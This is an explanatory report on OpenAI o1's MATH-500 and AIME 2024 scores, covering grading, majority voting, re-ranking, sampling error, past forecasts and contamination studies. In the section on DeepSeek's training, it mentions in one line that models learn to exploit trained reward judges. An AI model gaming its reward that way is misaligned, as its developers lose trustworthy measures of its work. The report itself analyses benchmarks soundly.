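# OpenAI o1's scores on MATH and AIME 2024

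## The two exams, the reported scores and how the answers were chosen

OpenAI o1 is a large language model, a program that writes text one fragment, or token, at a time. The US company OpenAI trained it to reason at length before answering and announced it on 12 September 2024. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024), reports that o1 scored 94.8% on MATH, a public dataset of school competition problems, and 83.3% on the 2024 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a harder US contest. GPT-4o, then the company's general-purpose model, scored 60.3% and 13.4%. OpenAI marked each MATH answer individually, but for the AIME figure o1 answered every problem 64 times and OpenAI marked only the most common answer.

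### What the exams ask

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from US high-school competitions, 7,500 for training models and 5,000 for testing them. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. In one easy problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must find how many different pairs he can pick. The answer is 7, because he can pick two yellows or any of six pairs of different colours.

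A model can include any amount of working, which isn't graded, but it must put the final answer inside a "boxed" command. A program extracts the answer, applies rules that treat equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number, and compares it with the reference answer. These rules matter. Vals AI, a company that tests models, replaced the original answer-reading code with a later grader because it found the later one much more reliable.

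Most evaluations of reasoning models use MATH-500, a subset of 500 test problems that comes from an earlier OpenAI paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step*. In late 2026, it is used mainly for research on small models. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) still uses it for a four-billion-parameter model, while Vals AI has archived its MATH-500 page.

The AIME is a live contest run by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which invites at least the top 2.5% of scorers on the AMC 10 and at least the top 5% on the AMC 12, both qualifying exams. Contestants get three hours for 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The rules, as reprinted in Art of Problem Solving's *2024 AIME I Problems*, ban calculators and give neither partial credit nor a penalty for wrong answers. The MAA sets two versions a year, and although a student may sit only one, a model can be tested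 on both, for a total of 30 problems.

The second question of the 2024 AIME I illustrates the exam's style. The task is to find xy, given that x and y are both greater than 1 and log_x(y^x) = log_y(x^(4y)) = 10. Bringing the exponents down gives x·log_x(y) = 10 and 4y·log_y(x) = 10. The only trick is to notice that the two logarithms are reciprocals, so multiplying the equations gives 4xy = 100 and xy = 25. The forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that the main idea of an AIME problem is almost always obvious to someone who has seen enough similar ones, and that the difficulty lies in calculating correctly at 12 minutes a question.

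### The scores of September 2024

OpenAI's appendix has these figures, in per cent:

| Measure | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, single-sample accuracy | 60.3 | 85.5 | 94.8 |
| AIME 2024, single-sample accuracy | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2024, consensus score | 13.4 | 56.7 | 83.3 |

Single-sample accuracy, often written pass@1, is the average share of problems answered correctly when each answer is scored separately. The consensus score, or cons@64, is the share of problems for which the most common of 64 sampled answers is correct. MATH has no consensus row, so its 94.8% score did not involve voting.

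The appendix labels the first row "MATH", but the test was MATH-500. OpenAI (2024) listed the same three scores under that name on a page it published the same day about a smaller model, o1-mini. OpenAI's public testing code, *simple-evals*, also has a note that models from o1 onwards are tested on MATH-500. Neither 60.3% nor 85.5% of 500 is a whole number, so these scores are probably averages over several runs.

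Outsiders could not check the right-hand column at first, because on 12 September OpenAI released only o1-mini and o1-preview, which it called an early version. O1-mini scored 90.0% on MATH-500 and 70.0% on the AIME. The full o1 came out on 5 December 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Developers got a further-trained version on 17 December, for which OpenAI reported single-sample scores of 96.4% on MATH and 79.2% on AIME 2024. (On the same page, OpenAI lists o1-preview at 42.0% on the AIME, not 44.6%.) The September scores therefore held up in a model that people could use. That model also needed on average 60% fewer reasoning tokens than o1-preview for a given request. Outside support comes from *o1* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, which lists the December model at 95% on the hardest of the five MATH levels. Epoch AI now ranks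 that model 124th of 248.

The scores in the GPT-4o column are less certain. In the text of its announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 12% on the AIME, or 1.8 problems out of 15, but its table lists 9.3% and 13.4%. OpenAI did not explain the difference, which is small.

The discrepancy on MATH is larger. OpenAI's testing code lists the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o at 76.6% and 75.9%, about 16 points above the announcement's 60.3%. The smaller problem set, MATH-500, is unlikely to be the cause, because the Chinese company DeepSeek later reported 74.6% on it for the May version. Different prompts and marking rules may explain the gap; OpenAI warns that such tests are sensitive to prompting. With these higher GPT-4o scores, o1's lead on MATH was probably closer to 20 points than to the 34 in the table. GPT-4o's AIME score looks more reliable, because DeepSeek also lists it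 as 9.3%.

### What OpenAI disclosed of the training

OpenAI credited the gains to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts it towards the behaviour that earned reward. OpenAI applied this training to o1's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its final answer. According to OpenAI, this taught o1 to catch its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when the current one fails.

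OpenAI published a few of o1-preview's chains of thought as samples. *Päättelyn oppiminen laajan kielimallin (LLM) kanssa* (2024), the Finnish edition of the company's announcement, prints one in full. In it, the model decodes a cipher in which two letters stand for one. It counts 22 letters in the last word but can't find enough to form 11 pairs. After several failed attempts, it numbers the letters one by one, finds 20, and decodes the word as "strawberry".

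Two charts accompanying the announcement plot single-sample accuracy on the AIME against compute on a logarithmic scale. One shows the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and the other shows test-time compute, which a model uses to answer a question. Accuracy rises smoothly in both. Because the scale is logarithmic, a steady climb means that going from ten units of compute to a hundred adds about as many points as going from one to ten. OpenAI found the same pattern with o1's successor, o3, which still showed clear gains from about ten times more compute in both training and reasoning. For the scores in the table, OpenAI ran o1 at its maximum test-time compute setting unless it noted otherwise.

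The announcement left out the model's size, the problems it trained on, the rule for rewarding an answer and the amount of compute. The system card of December 2024 added little about the training data. *Higher Reasoning*, a news item, summarises the card's description as a mix of public, licensed and proprietary material with a focus on technical and academic sources. OpenAI also hid the raw chains of thought from users and showed a summary written by the model. It wanted to be able to monitor chains that it had not trained to look acceptable, and it also listed competitive advantage among its reasons.

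### An open version of the method

Four months later, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described a method of this kind in detail. It shows that a fairly simple method is enough to get comparable scores, though OpenAI may have used a different one.

DeepSeek started from a base model that had learned only to continue text and gave it problems with checkable answers. For each problem the model wrote 16 solutions. A fixed rule rewarded a solution for a correct final answer and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. The procedure then compared each solution with the other 15:

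advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right, and count only the reward for correctness, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25, so each right solution gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens of the right solutions more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, within limits on how much the model may change in one update. The model learns nothing about correctness from a problem it always or never solves, because all 16 rewards are equal. DeepSeek did not use a trained model to judge the reasoning because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges in long training runs.

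Over 10,400 training updates, each on 32 problems, R1-Zero's single-sample accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The first version of the paper gave the final score as 71.0%, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats that figure. On the hardest MATH problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The solutions grew longer, although no one had asked for length, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. This stage cost about $202,000 in rented computing, not counting the base model.

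R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built a more polished model, R1, in several stages. After a first round of work towards a more readable, conversational style, the AIME score was 59.0%. A further round of reinforcement learning on reasoning brought it back up to 74.0%. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 and 97.3% on MATH-500, compared with 79.2% and 96.4% for OpenAI's December o1.

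### Voting among 64 answers

A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so it can give a different answer each time it tries the same problem. Voting takes several of these answers and chooses the most common one. This doesn't require knowing the right answer, but the answers must be short enough to compare. AIME answers are ideal because they are whole numbers below 1,000.

A model might answer four problems correctly with probabilities 1.0, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3. On the third problem, it gives six different wrong answers, each with probability 0.1, while on the fourth it gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.5.

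| Problem | Chance of the right answer | Chance of the commonest wrong answer | Expected votes out of 64, right against wrong | Usual result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | none | 64 to 0 | right |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 58 to 6 | right |
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 26 to 6 | right |
| D | 0.3 | 0.5 | 19 to 32 | wrong |

Single-sample accuracy is the average of the four chances, (1.0 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.3) ÷ 4, or 65%. With 64 votes, the model gets A, B and C right almost every time and D about 3% of the time, so the expected consensus score is just under 76%. With more votes, the chance of getting D right approaches zero and the score approaches 75%. Voting raises the chance of getting C right from 40% to nearly 100% because the model's wrong answers vary, but it lowers the chance on D because the model tends to repeat the same wrong answer.

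More samples cannot fix a problem like D. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that majority voting levels off as samples increase, because rare correct solutions do not change which answer is the most common. Such problems are not rare, at least for weak models. In an experiment in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, a small base model gave both right and wrong answers on 125 of 256 training problems, and the majority vote was wrong on 41 of those 125.

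In OpenAI's table, voting added 4 points for GPT-4o, 12 for o1-preview and 9 for o1. GPT-4o gained little because its right answers on most AIME problems, if it had any, were too rare to win the vote. Voting does not explain o1's advance, because o1 scored 74.4% with a single answer per problem, while o1-preview scored 56.7% with a vote of 64 answers. The fair comparison for o1's headline 83.3% is GPT-4o's 13.4%, which also came from a vote of 64 answers.

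### Re-ranking 1,000 answers

OpenAI reported a third AIME figure for o1, in the text only: 93%, or 13.9 problems out of 15, "when re-ranking 1000 samples with a learned scoring function". The scorer is a second model that is trained to estimate whether a solution is correct and is not given the official answer. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) describes the two usual ways to use such scores: take the answer of the highest-scoring solution, or hold a vote in which each solution counts in proportion to its score. OpenAI did not disclose which method it used or how it trained the scorer.

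Re-ranking can produce a correct answer to problem D, because about 300 of the 1,000 samples are right and the scorer only has to rank one of them first. In principle it can also work on much harder problems. If the model succeeds once in a thousand tries on average, 1,000 samples have a 63% chance of containing at least one correct solution. Scoring then becomes the hard part, since the scorer may have to rank a single correct solution above 999 wrong ones.

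OpenAI had met this limit before, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Accuracy improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the scorer rates highly. *Let's Verify Step by Step* used a scorer that rated each step of a solution. With up to 1,860 candidates per problem, it solved 78% of the 500 problems, according to systems-analysis.ru's *MATH 500*. o1 later scored 17 points higher with one answer per problem. Re-ranking still raised o1's AIME score 10 points above plain voting, which suggests a good scorer, but OpenAI disclosed too little for outsiders to test it.

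Researchers are still working on trained checkers in 2026, now for whole proofs, which have no short answer to vote on. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares ways of catching invalid proofs while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. On a set of Putnam competition solutions, a vote among 16 verdicts from a deliberately weak model caught 38% of the invalid proofs, while a system built on the same model with a specially trained validator caught 90%.

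OpenAI also used the 93% to compare o1 with people. It wrote that a score of 13.9 places o1 among the top 500 students in the country and above the cutoff for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. But that score came from using a trained scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts at each question, an advantage no student has. The claim about the top 500 probably holds for single answers too, since o1 averaged 11.1 out of 15 that way and OpenAI placed o1-mini in roughly the same group with about 11. The claim about the Olympiad cutoff is less certain, because the MAA selects students by an index that adds the AMC 12 score to a multiple of the AIME score.

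### Sampling error

Both tests are small samples from a much larger stock of possible problems, and a different set of the same difficulty would have given a somewhat different score. For a score p on n problems, the usual margin at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For MATH, with p = 0.948 and n = 500, the margin is about 2 points either way, so the result is consistent with a true accuracy of roughly 93% to 97%. For AIME, with p = 0.833 and n = 30, the margin is about 13 points. The AIME score of 83.3% is 25 problems out of 30, and each problem is worth 3.3 points. The formula is rough for so few problems. The Wilson interval, which is a better approximation, runs from 66% to 93%.

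Drawing more answers does not shrink this margin much, because it removes the random variation in the model's answers but not the variation due to which 30 problems the examiners set. For o1's single-sample score of 74.4%, the formula gives a margin of 16 points. This is an upper limit because the score is already an average over repeated answers.

With margins of this size, o1's lead over GPT-4o on the AIME is not in doubt, since it is 70 points, or 21 problems, on the consensus score. The 14-point disagreement about GPT-4o's own MATH score is also too large to be chance, because the margin there is about 4 points. Smaller differences are less certain. Between September and December, o1 gained 4.8 points on the AIME, which is less than one and a half problems. A comparison between two models on the same exam is somewhat more precise than their separate margins imply, because both get the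 same easy and hard questions. Even so, DeepSeek-R1's lead over the December o1 on AIME 2024, 79.8% to 79.2%, is only about a fifth of one problem.

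## What forecasters had expected of MATH

When MATH appeared in March 2021, the best language model solved 6.9% of it, and the benchmark's creators doubted that larger models alone would do much better. Professional forecasters expected a top score of about 52% by June 2025. OpenAI reported a score of 94.8% for o1 nine months before that date.

### The 2021 baselines

Hendrycks and colleagues tested versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two families of OpenAI models, on MATH. The models ranged from 0.1 billion to 175 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Their scores ranged from 3.0% to 6.9%. The best was a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and extra training on millions of mathematics exercises. The largest GPT-3 model, which was given only a few worked examples rather than extra training, scored 5.2%.

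Six university students also each had an hour to solve 20 random MATH problems by hand. One who disliked mathematics solved 8, and three others solved 13, 14 and 15. The top two solved 18. One of them had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and missed problems only because of small arithmetic errors.

"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" estimates that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. The estimate assumes a log-linear trend, in which every tenfold increase in size adds the same number of points. The results for the smallest and largest GPT-2 models are enough to reproduce it. Going from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters raised accuracy from 5.4% to 6.9%, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, the remaining 33 points would take about 26 more tenfold increases, and 1.5 × 10⁹ × 10²⁶ is roughly 10³⁵.

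A slope based on a difference of 1.5 points is unreliable, but sampling error does not explain why the estimate failed. Even the steepest slope within the margin of error gives about 10²⁵ parameters, which is still impractical. The estimate failed because it assumed that accuracy would keep rising with size at the same rate, as if training data and ways of answering would not change. The paper's own results were evidence against this assumption. With the extra exercises, the smallest GPT-2 roughly matched a GPT-3 model 130 times larger that had trained on MATH but not on the exercises. Hendrycks and colleagues did correctly conclude that progress would need new algorithms.

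"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported that models did worse when they wrote out a solution before answering. Within about a year, having models write out the steps had become one of the main ways to raise their scores.

### The Hypermind forecasts and Minerva

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the dataset's creators, commissioned forecasts in August 2021 from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to their accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best MATH score on 30 June of each of the next four years. Steinhardt found their predictions surprisingly high. He wrote that he would be "super-impressed" by 80%, which the forecast trend would reach in about 2028.

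| 30 June | Hypermind forecast, 2021 (%) | Best score reported (%) | Model and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7 | 50.3 | Minerva, majority vote |
| 2023 | 21 | 69.6 | Fine-tuned GPT-4, majority vote |
| 2024 | 31 | 91.1 | Mathematics version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, choosing among 256 answers |
| 2025 | 52 | 98.2 | o4-mini, on MATH-500 |

Google made Minerva, a model with 540 billion parameters, by further training its existing language model PaLM on scientific papers and web pages. The web pages kept their formulas, which earlier datasets had often removed. The prompt included worked solutions so that the model would write out its reasoning before the answer. Minerva solved only about a third of the MATH problems when it gave a single answer to each, and taking a majority vote among many samples added almost 17 points.

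Based on the 2021 trend, a model of Minerva's size should have scored about 10%. Scores also rose with model size nearly six times as fast as in 2021. The full model beat a version with 62 billion parameters by 7 points, or about 7.5 points per tenfold increase in parameters.

Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the day of the first deadline. If it had published a day later, the official record at the deadline would still have been around 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. The first miss was therefore as large as it was partly because of luck, but luck doesn't explain the misses of the following years.

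Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, but Eli Lifland, who took part, thought it 90% likely that Minerva's score would have been above his 95th percentile even without that limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to predict the 2026 score with a tool that had no such limit. Minerva's 50.3% was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast. Researchers in the field were probably no better at forecasting. At least one had told the MATH team that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

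### The scores of 2024 and 2025

A specialised Google model passed 90% on MATH before o1 did. In *Google’s Special Secret A.I. Model Is Likely To Beat You*, Zafar reports Google's May 2024 figures for a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for mathematics. It scored 80.6% with one answer per problem and 91.1% when a scoring model picked one of 256 solutions. o1's advance in September was to reach 94.8% without any such selection.

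The earlier records in the table benefit from selecting among several answers to each problem, so single-answer scores are a useful second measure. Minerva scored about 33% with single answers. In December 2023, *Gemini* (2023) listed GPT-4 at 52.9% and Google's own Gemini Ultra at 53.2%, each with four worked examples in the prompt. The top single-answer score reached 80.6% in May 2024 and 94.8% in September. Single-answer scores thus rose fastest after 2023, when the record with voting was already near 70%.

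Codesota's *o4-mini (high)* lists a June 2025 score of 98.2% for o4-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model. OpenAI lists its larger o3 at 98.1%, a difference of half a problem in 500. Both models worked without tools on MATH-500, according to the notes in *simple evals continue*, a copy of OpenAI's testing code. OpenAI stopped adding new models to its own table in July 2025.

### What the rules excluded

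The forecasts covered only scores from models that had not trained on the test problems and did not use a calculator or run programs. The models could write out their reasoning and train on anything else. Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of the 2021 paper, defended the ban on calculators and programs, saying that a program often removes the need for cleverness. For example, a short script can sometimes try every possible answer to an AIME problem. The students in 2021 had also worked without calculators.

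This rule excluded an August 2023 score of 84.3% by GPT-4, which used a tool for writing and running code. The exclusion made little difference, because Google reported a higher score within a year.

The rule about test problems mattered more. OpenAI's paper *Let's Verify Step by Step* reported both the 69.6% and the 78% reached with a trained scorer. Steinhardt disqualified the 78% because the scorer had trained on part of the official test set. Most forecasts for June 2023 lay between the two scores, so his decision determined whether forecasters had expected too much or too little.

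### Forecasts made after Minerva

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecast for June 2023. He reached 71% in two ways. First, he extended the trend. Accuracy had risen by almost three points a month, which would give 85% a year later, but progress on a new test usually slows after an early jump, so he assumed 60% of the old pace. Second, he added up improvements that seemed within reach, such as better ways of choosing among answers, more mathematical training data and a better-trained base model, which came to about 21 points. He settled on a median of 73%, partly because he had been too low before and partly because the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was at 74%. Hypermind's new median was 64.1%.

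All three forecasts were within six points of the official 69.6%. Steinhardt had also correctly identified most of the causes, though he overlooked that a larger model would normally be trained on more data. He thought the most promising cause was choosing answers by a better method than voting. Minerva's smaller version had produced at least one correct solution in 256 attempts on at least 68% of problems, far more than it answered correctly by voting. Google's 91.1% came from this kind of selection, which added more than 10 points to Gemini's single-answer score.

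Longer-range forecasts were also too low. In July 2022, the Metaculus median was 83% for June 2024 and 88% for June 2025, but the actual scores were 91.1% and 98.2%. For 2025, the expected error rate of 12% was more than six times the actual rate of 1.8%. These forecasts came from the Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), whose final resolution was due in August 2025 and still pending that October.

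In a second Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), forecasters predicted the best score by 2025. Their closing median was 95.05%, and the question resolved at 94.8%. The question stayed open until 1 January 2025, more than three months after OpenAI had published o1's score. Forecasters could therefore look up the answer, so the close match isn't evidence of good forecasting. The resolution is also doubtful, since OpenAI had reported 96.4% for the newer o1 on 17 December 2024.

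The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is a fairer test, because the participants made their forecasts that year. Its 169 participants included superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records, and experts in fields such as AI. In the first round, held around the time of Minerva's release, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was only 55%. They later raised their forecasts, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters still gave the eventual result a probability of 9.3%, and AI experts gave it 21.4%.

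The experts did better here, but the two groups were about equally accurate over the tournament's 38 questions with known answers. Participants also did not underestimate technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to be cheaper than it turned out to be, and they greatly overestimated carbon capture.

### A bet against short timelines

In April 2022, two months before Minerva, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* in response to a claim that AI might become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. They listed seven milestones and offered to bet at even odds that no more than one would occur by the start of 2026. They also offered a version that ran to 2030, at odds of three to one in their favour. The milestones included a score above 90% on MATH without a calculator, an IMO gold medal, and a robot that could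 unload a dishwasher as fast as a person without breaking anything.

Two people accepted the bet, one for each deadline. Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023 and Besiroglu on 23 December, although the best eligible MATH score was still far below 90% on both dates. Barnett conceded because he now expected to lose and saw no point in winning on a technicality. His expectation proved correct, since two milestones were enough to lose the bet, and models passed the MATH milestone in 2024 and reached gold-medal level on the IMO in July 2025.

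### Was MATH just easy?

After Minerva's result, Barnett put his chance of winning at about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 one. He wrote in the comments under the bet that he had mainly learned that the dataset was easier than he had thought, rather than something about the mathematical ability of language models. By then he had downloaded the dataset instead of relying on quoted examples, and had found many problems that an ordinary algebra program could solve. He later estimated that about 80% of the problems were "plug-and-chug", meaning they only required applying a known method. He also thought the 6.9% baseline was weak because it came from a small, old model.

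One of the people who had taken the bet replied that a weak baseline was not reassuring. If better prompts and cleaner data could raise the score so much, the commenter argued, then the models of 2021 already had much of the ability and nobody had drawn it out, so Barnett should have expected faster progress in general, not only on MATH. The commenter offered a second bet on a substitute for MATH, but Barnett declined, saying he knew of no other good dataset.

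Barnett's point about the easier problems was reasonable, and Minerva's score could have come largely from them. But he was wrong that the 2021 team had fine-tuned nothing larger than GPT-2. They had also fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, which scored 5.6%. The student results don't suggest that the test was trivial either, since a university student who disliked mathematics missed 12 of 20 problems.

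The later scores are harder to reconcile with his reading. If 80% of MATH is routine and the rest is hard, a model that is good only at routine work should score no higher than about 80%. o1 missed 5.2% of the problems, so even if all of those were hard ones, it solved about three-quarters of the hard problems.

Results on the hardest problems support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* covers the top difficulty level, with problems from contests such as the AMC 12 and the AIME. Epoch AI lists scores of 41% for the general version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and 51% for GPT-4o, both from May 2024. The December 2024 version of o1 scored 95%, and the best score since is 98%. These problems were not easy for the leading models of early 2024, so unless the newer models had seen the answers, they had become much better at competition mathematics.

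### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did better on mathematics in 2025, at least over a single year. In the 2025 survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people predicted end-of-year scores on tests including FrontierMath, whose problems are far harder than those in MATH. The best FrontierMath score was 2% when the survey opened and rose to 24% when OpenAI announced o3. Epoch AI reports a median forecast of 40% and a final result of 40.7%.

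Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were not a representative sample of experts. That expectation doesn't seem to explain their accuracy, because respondents who thought it would take longer did about as well. The respondents as a whole were less accurate on some other tests. They predicted 62% on a set of cybersecurity tasks, where the result was 82%, and 88% on a well-known programming test, where the result was 80.9%.

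Metaculus forecasters overestimated the FrontierMath result by a wide margin. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024) shows a median of 65.7% among 15 forecasters early in the year, and the eventual score was below even their lower quartile of 52%. The forecasts from 2022 had been too low for the IMO, where superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of a gold medal by 2025 and experts gave 8.6%.

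## Whether the test problems had leaked into training

Contamination, the presence of test problems or close copies of them in a model's training data, may have raised o1's scores a little, but it does not explain o1's lead over GPT-4o. OpenAI's training data almost certainly included some MATH problems, but o1-preview and o1-mini did just as well on hard MATH problems after researchers changed the numbers. On AIME, o1 averaged 81.7% with single answers on the 2025 papers, which students sat after o1's release, compared with the 74.4% OpenAI had reported for 2024.

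### Three ways to inflate a score

In the simplest form of contamination, a model memorises an answer because the problem and its solution appear often enough in the training text. The model can then reproduce the answer without working it out, but it fails if someone changes a number in the question.

Close copies are harder to detect. People repost competition problems with new wording or numbers, and a model that has practised on them learns the method a test problem needs. The model will still succeed when the numbers change, but not when a small edit makes the method useless. It is debatable whether this is unfair, since students also prepare for the AIME by working through past exams, but it makes the score weaker evidence of how the model would do on unfamiliar problems.

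A score can also be too high without any leaked text. Developers who test many versions of a model on the same exam and keep the best one are partly selecting for luck on those questions. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on newly held contests, counts this as contamination too. OpenAI published a chart of o1's AIME accuracy at several stages of reinforcement learning, but it has not disclosed whether these results influenced any decisions about the model. The risk is greater on AIME, which has 30 problems, than on MATH-500, which has 500.

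### How OpenAI used the MATH test set

The MATH problems and their worked solutions had been public for three and a half years when OpenAI announced o1, and OpenAI had trained on most of the official test set in an earlier project. In the paper on that project, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a model to score solutions, using people's judgements of many solutions to each problem. They worried that the model would overfit to the 7,500 training problems, so they added 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems to the training set. They kept back the other 500, chosen uniformly at random, as the test set now called MATH-500.

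OpenAI has not disclosed whether it trained o1 on the enlarged set of 12,000 problems. If it did, that could explain why it tested o1 on MATH-500 rather than the full test set. The 500 test problems would still have been outside that training set, but o1 would have been trained on 24 times as many problems from the same collection.

Lightman and colleagues published the list of the 500 problems on GitHub, together with the judged solutions to the other problems. They also warned that people discuss MATH test problems on several websites, and that some of these problems were probably in the pretraining data of their own models, which were based on GPT-4. They searched their extra mathematical training text for matching strings and removed the matches, but such a filter can miss rephrased problems.

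Lightman and colleagues saw no clear signs of memorisation when they read their models' solutions. Their scorer regularly picked out correct solutions to problems that the model solved only a few per cent of the time. A model that had memorised the answers should solve such problems more often. The scorer still beat majority voting on 234 questions from science and mathematics exams newer than the pretraining data.

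This evidence concerns models from 2023, but the websites were still online when OpenAI trained GPT-4o and o1. GPT-4o was presumably trained on much of the same text as o1, yet it scored only 60% to 77% on MATH. Ordinary exposure during pretraining therefore can't explain the gap between their scores. Contamination could explain it only if o1's reinforcement learning included the problems or made the model better at recalling its pretraining text.

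### Asking a model to finish the question

Reinforcement learning can improve recall in this way. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, investigated why Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, improved on MATH-500 even when training gave rewards at random. A comparable Llama model from Meta gained little or got worse.

To check whether the test problems were in Qwen's training data, Wu and colleagues gave the model the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often it reproduced the remaining 40% exactly. One problem asks how many integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose version, reproduced the rest of this question from an even shorter opening that did not include 2²⁴, and then gave the correct answer, 7.

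| Test | Completed by Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Completed by Llama3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The bottom two rows are the control, because their problems are newer than the models. Qwen's ability to complete questions disappears there, so it can't come from skill at guessing how mathematics problems continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only the first 60% of the text. Longer excerpts leave less to guess, and when Wu and colleagues showed 80% of each question, even Llama completed 10% of the AIME 2025 problems.

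Wu and colleagues then repeated the training on arithmetic problems newly generated by a program. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards made training unstable. The earlier gains from random rewards had apparently come from the model recalling memorised material.

These results show that Qwen2.5 had memorised test problems, but they don't show that o1 had. Memorisation depends on what a company put into its training text and how often, and Llama, a large model also trained on web data, had not memorised MATH-500. Wu and colleagues tested only these two model families, and their test would be hard to repeat on o1. They had each model continue raw text, but OpenAI offers o1 only as a system that answers requests and hides its reasoning. If o1 refused or failed to complete a question, that would be weak evidence about whether the question was in its training text.

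### Changing the problems

Altered problems are a better test for a closed model, because researchers need only its answers. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 doctoral students write two new versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest of MATH's five levels. Both versions have a different answer from the original. The original method still solves the simple version, but a small edit makes it fail on the hard version, which needs a different and usually more difficult method.

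| Model | Original problems (%) | Simple changes (%) | Hard changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

MetaMath-13B, a small open model, shows what memorisation looks like in this test. It solved 32% of the original problems from MATH's training set but only 5% of those from the test set, and its score fell by more than half when the problems were changed in simple ways. The two o1 models' scores did not fall on the simple changes. If they had been repeating memorised answers, they would have given the original answers, which the changes had made wrong.

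The drop of about 16 points on the hard changes is more difficult to interpret, because part of it must come from the problems being harder, as intended. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed about 40% to a subtler kind of memorisation, in which the model applies a familiar technique without checking that it still fits. In one original problem, the task is to find all integers that satisfy an equation, while in the altered version it is to find the smallest. o1-mini worked out the new solutions, 10 and 13, but in a quarter of repeated trials it gave both instead of only 10. That looks like the effect of close copies in the training data. However, the 40% represents only about eight errors, so the true share could be between about 20% and 60%.

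o1-preview's lead over GPT-4o also grew as the problems moved further from the originals, from 21 points to 26 on the simple changes and 33 on the hard ones. If leaked problems had produced the lead, it should have shrunk.

In a second study, *Putnam-AXIOM*, Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) found that even simple changes to problems lowered scores. They used problems from the Putnam, a difficult contest for university students in North America, and wrote programs that rename the variables in 100 problems and also change the constants in 37 of them. o1-preview solved 51% of the originals and 43% of the variations, according to the paper's table. The abstract gives a drop of 19.6 points, which does not match. GPT-4o's score fell from 30% to 22%, so o1-preview led by 21 points on both sets.

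Gulati and colleagues attribute these drops to contamination. For comparison, they deliberately trained a model on the original problems until it had largely memorised them. Its score rose from 23% to 80% on the originals but only from 12% to 33% on the variations, which widened the gap from 11 points to 47. o1-preview's gap was 8 points, smaller than the other model's even before that training. Mild contamination could explain a gap of this size, but so could variations that are slightly harder than the originals.

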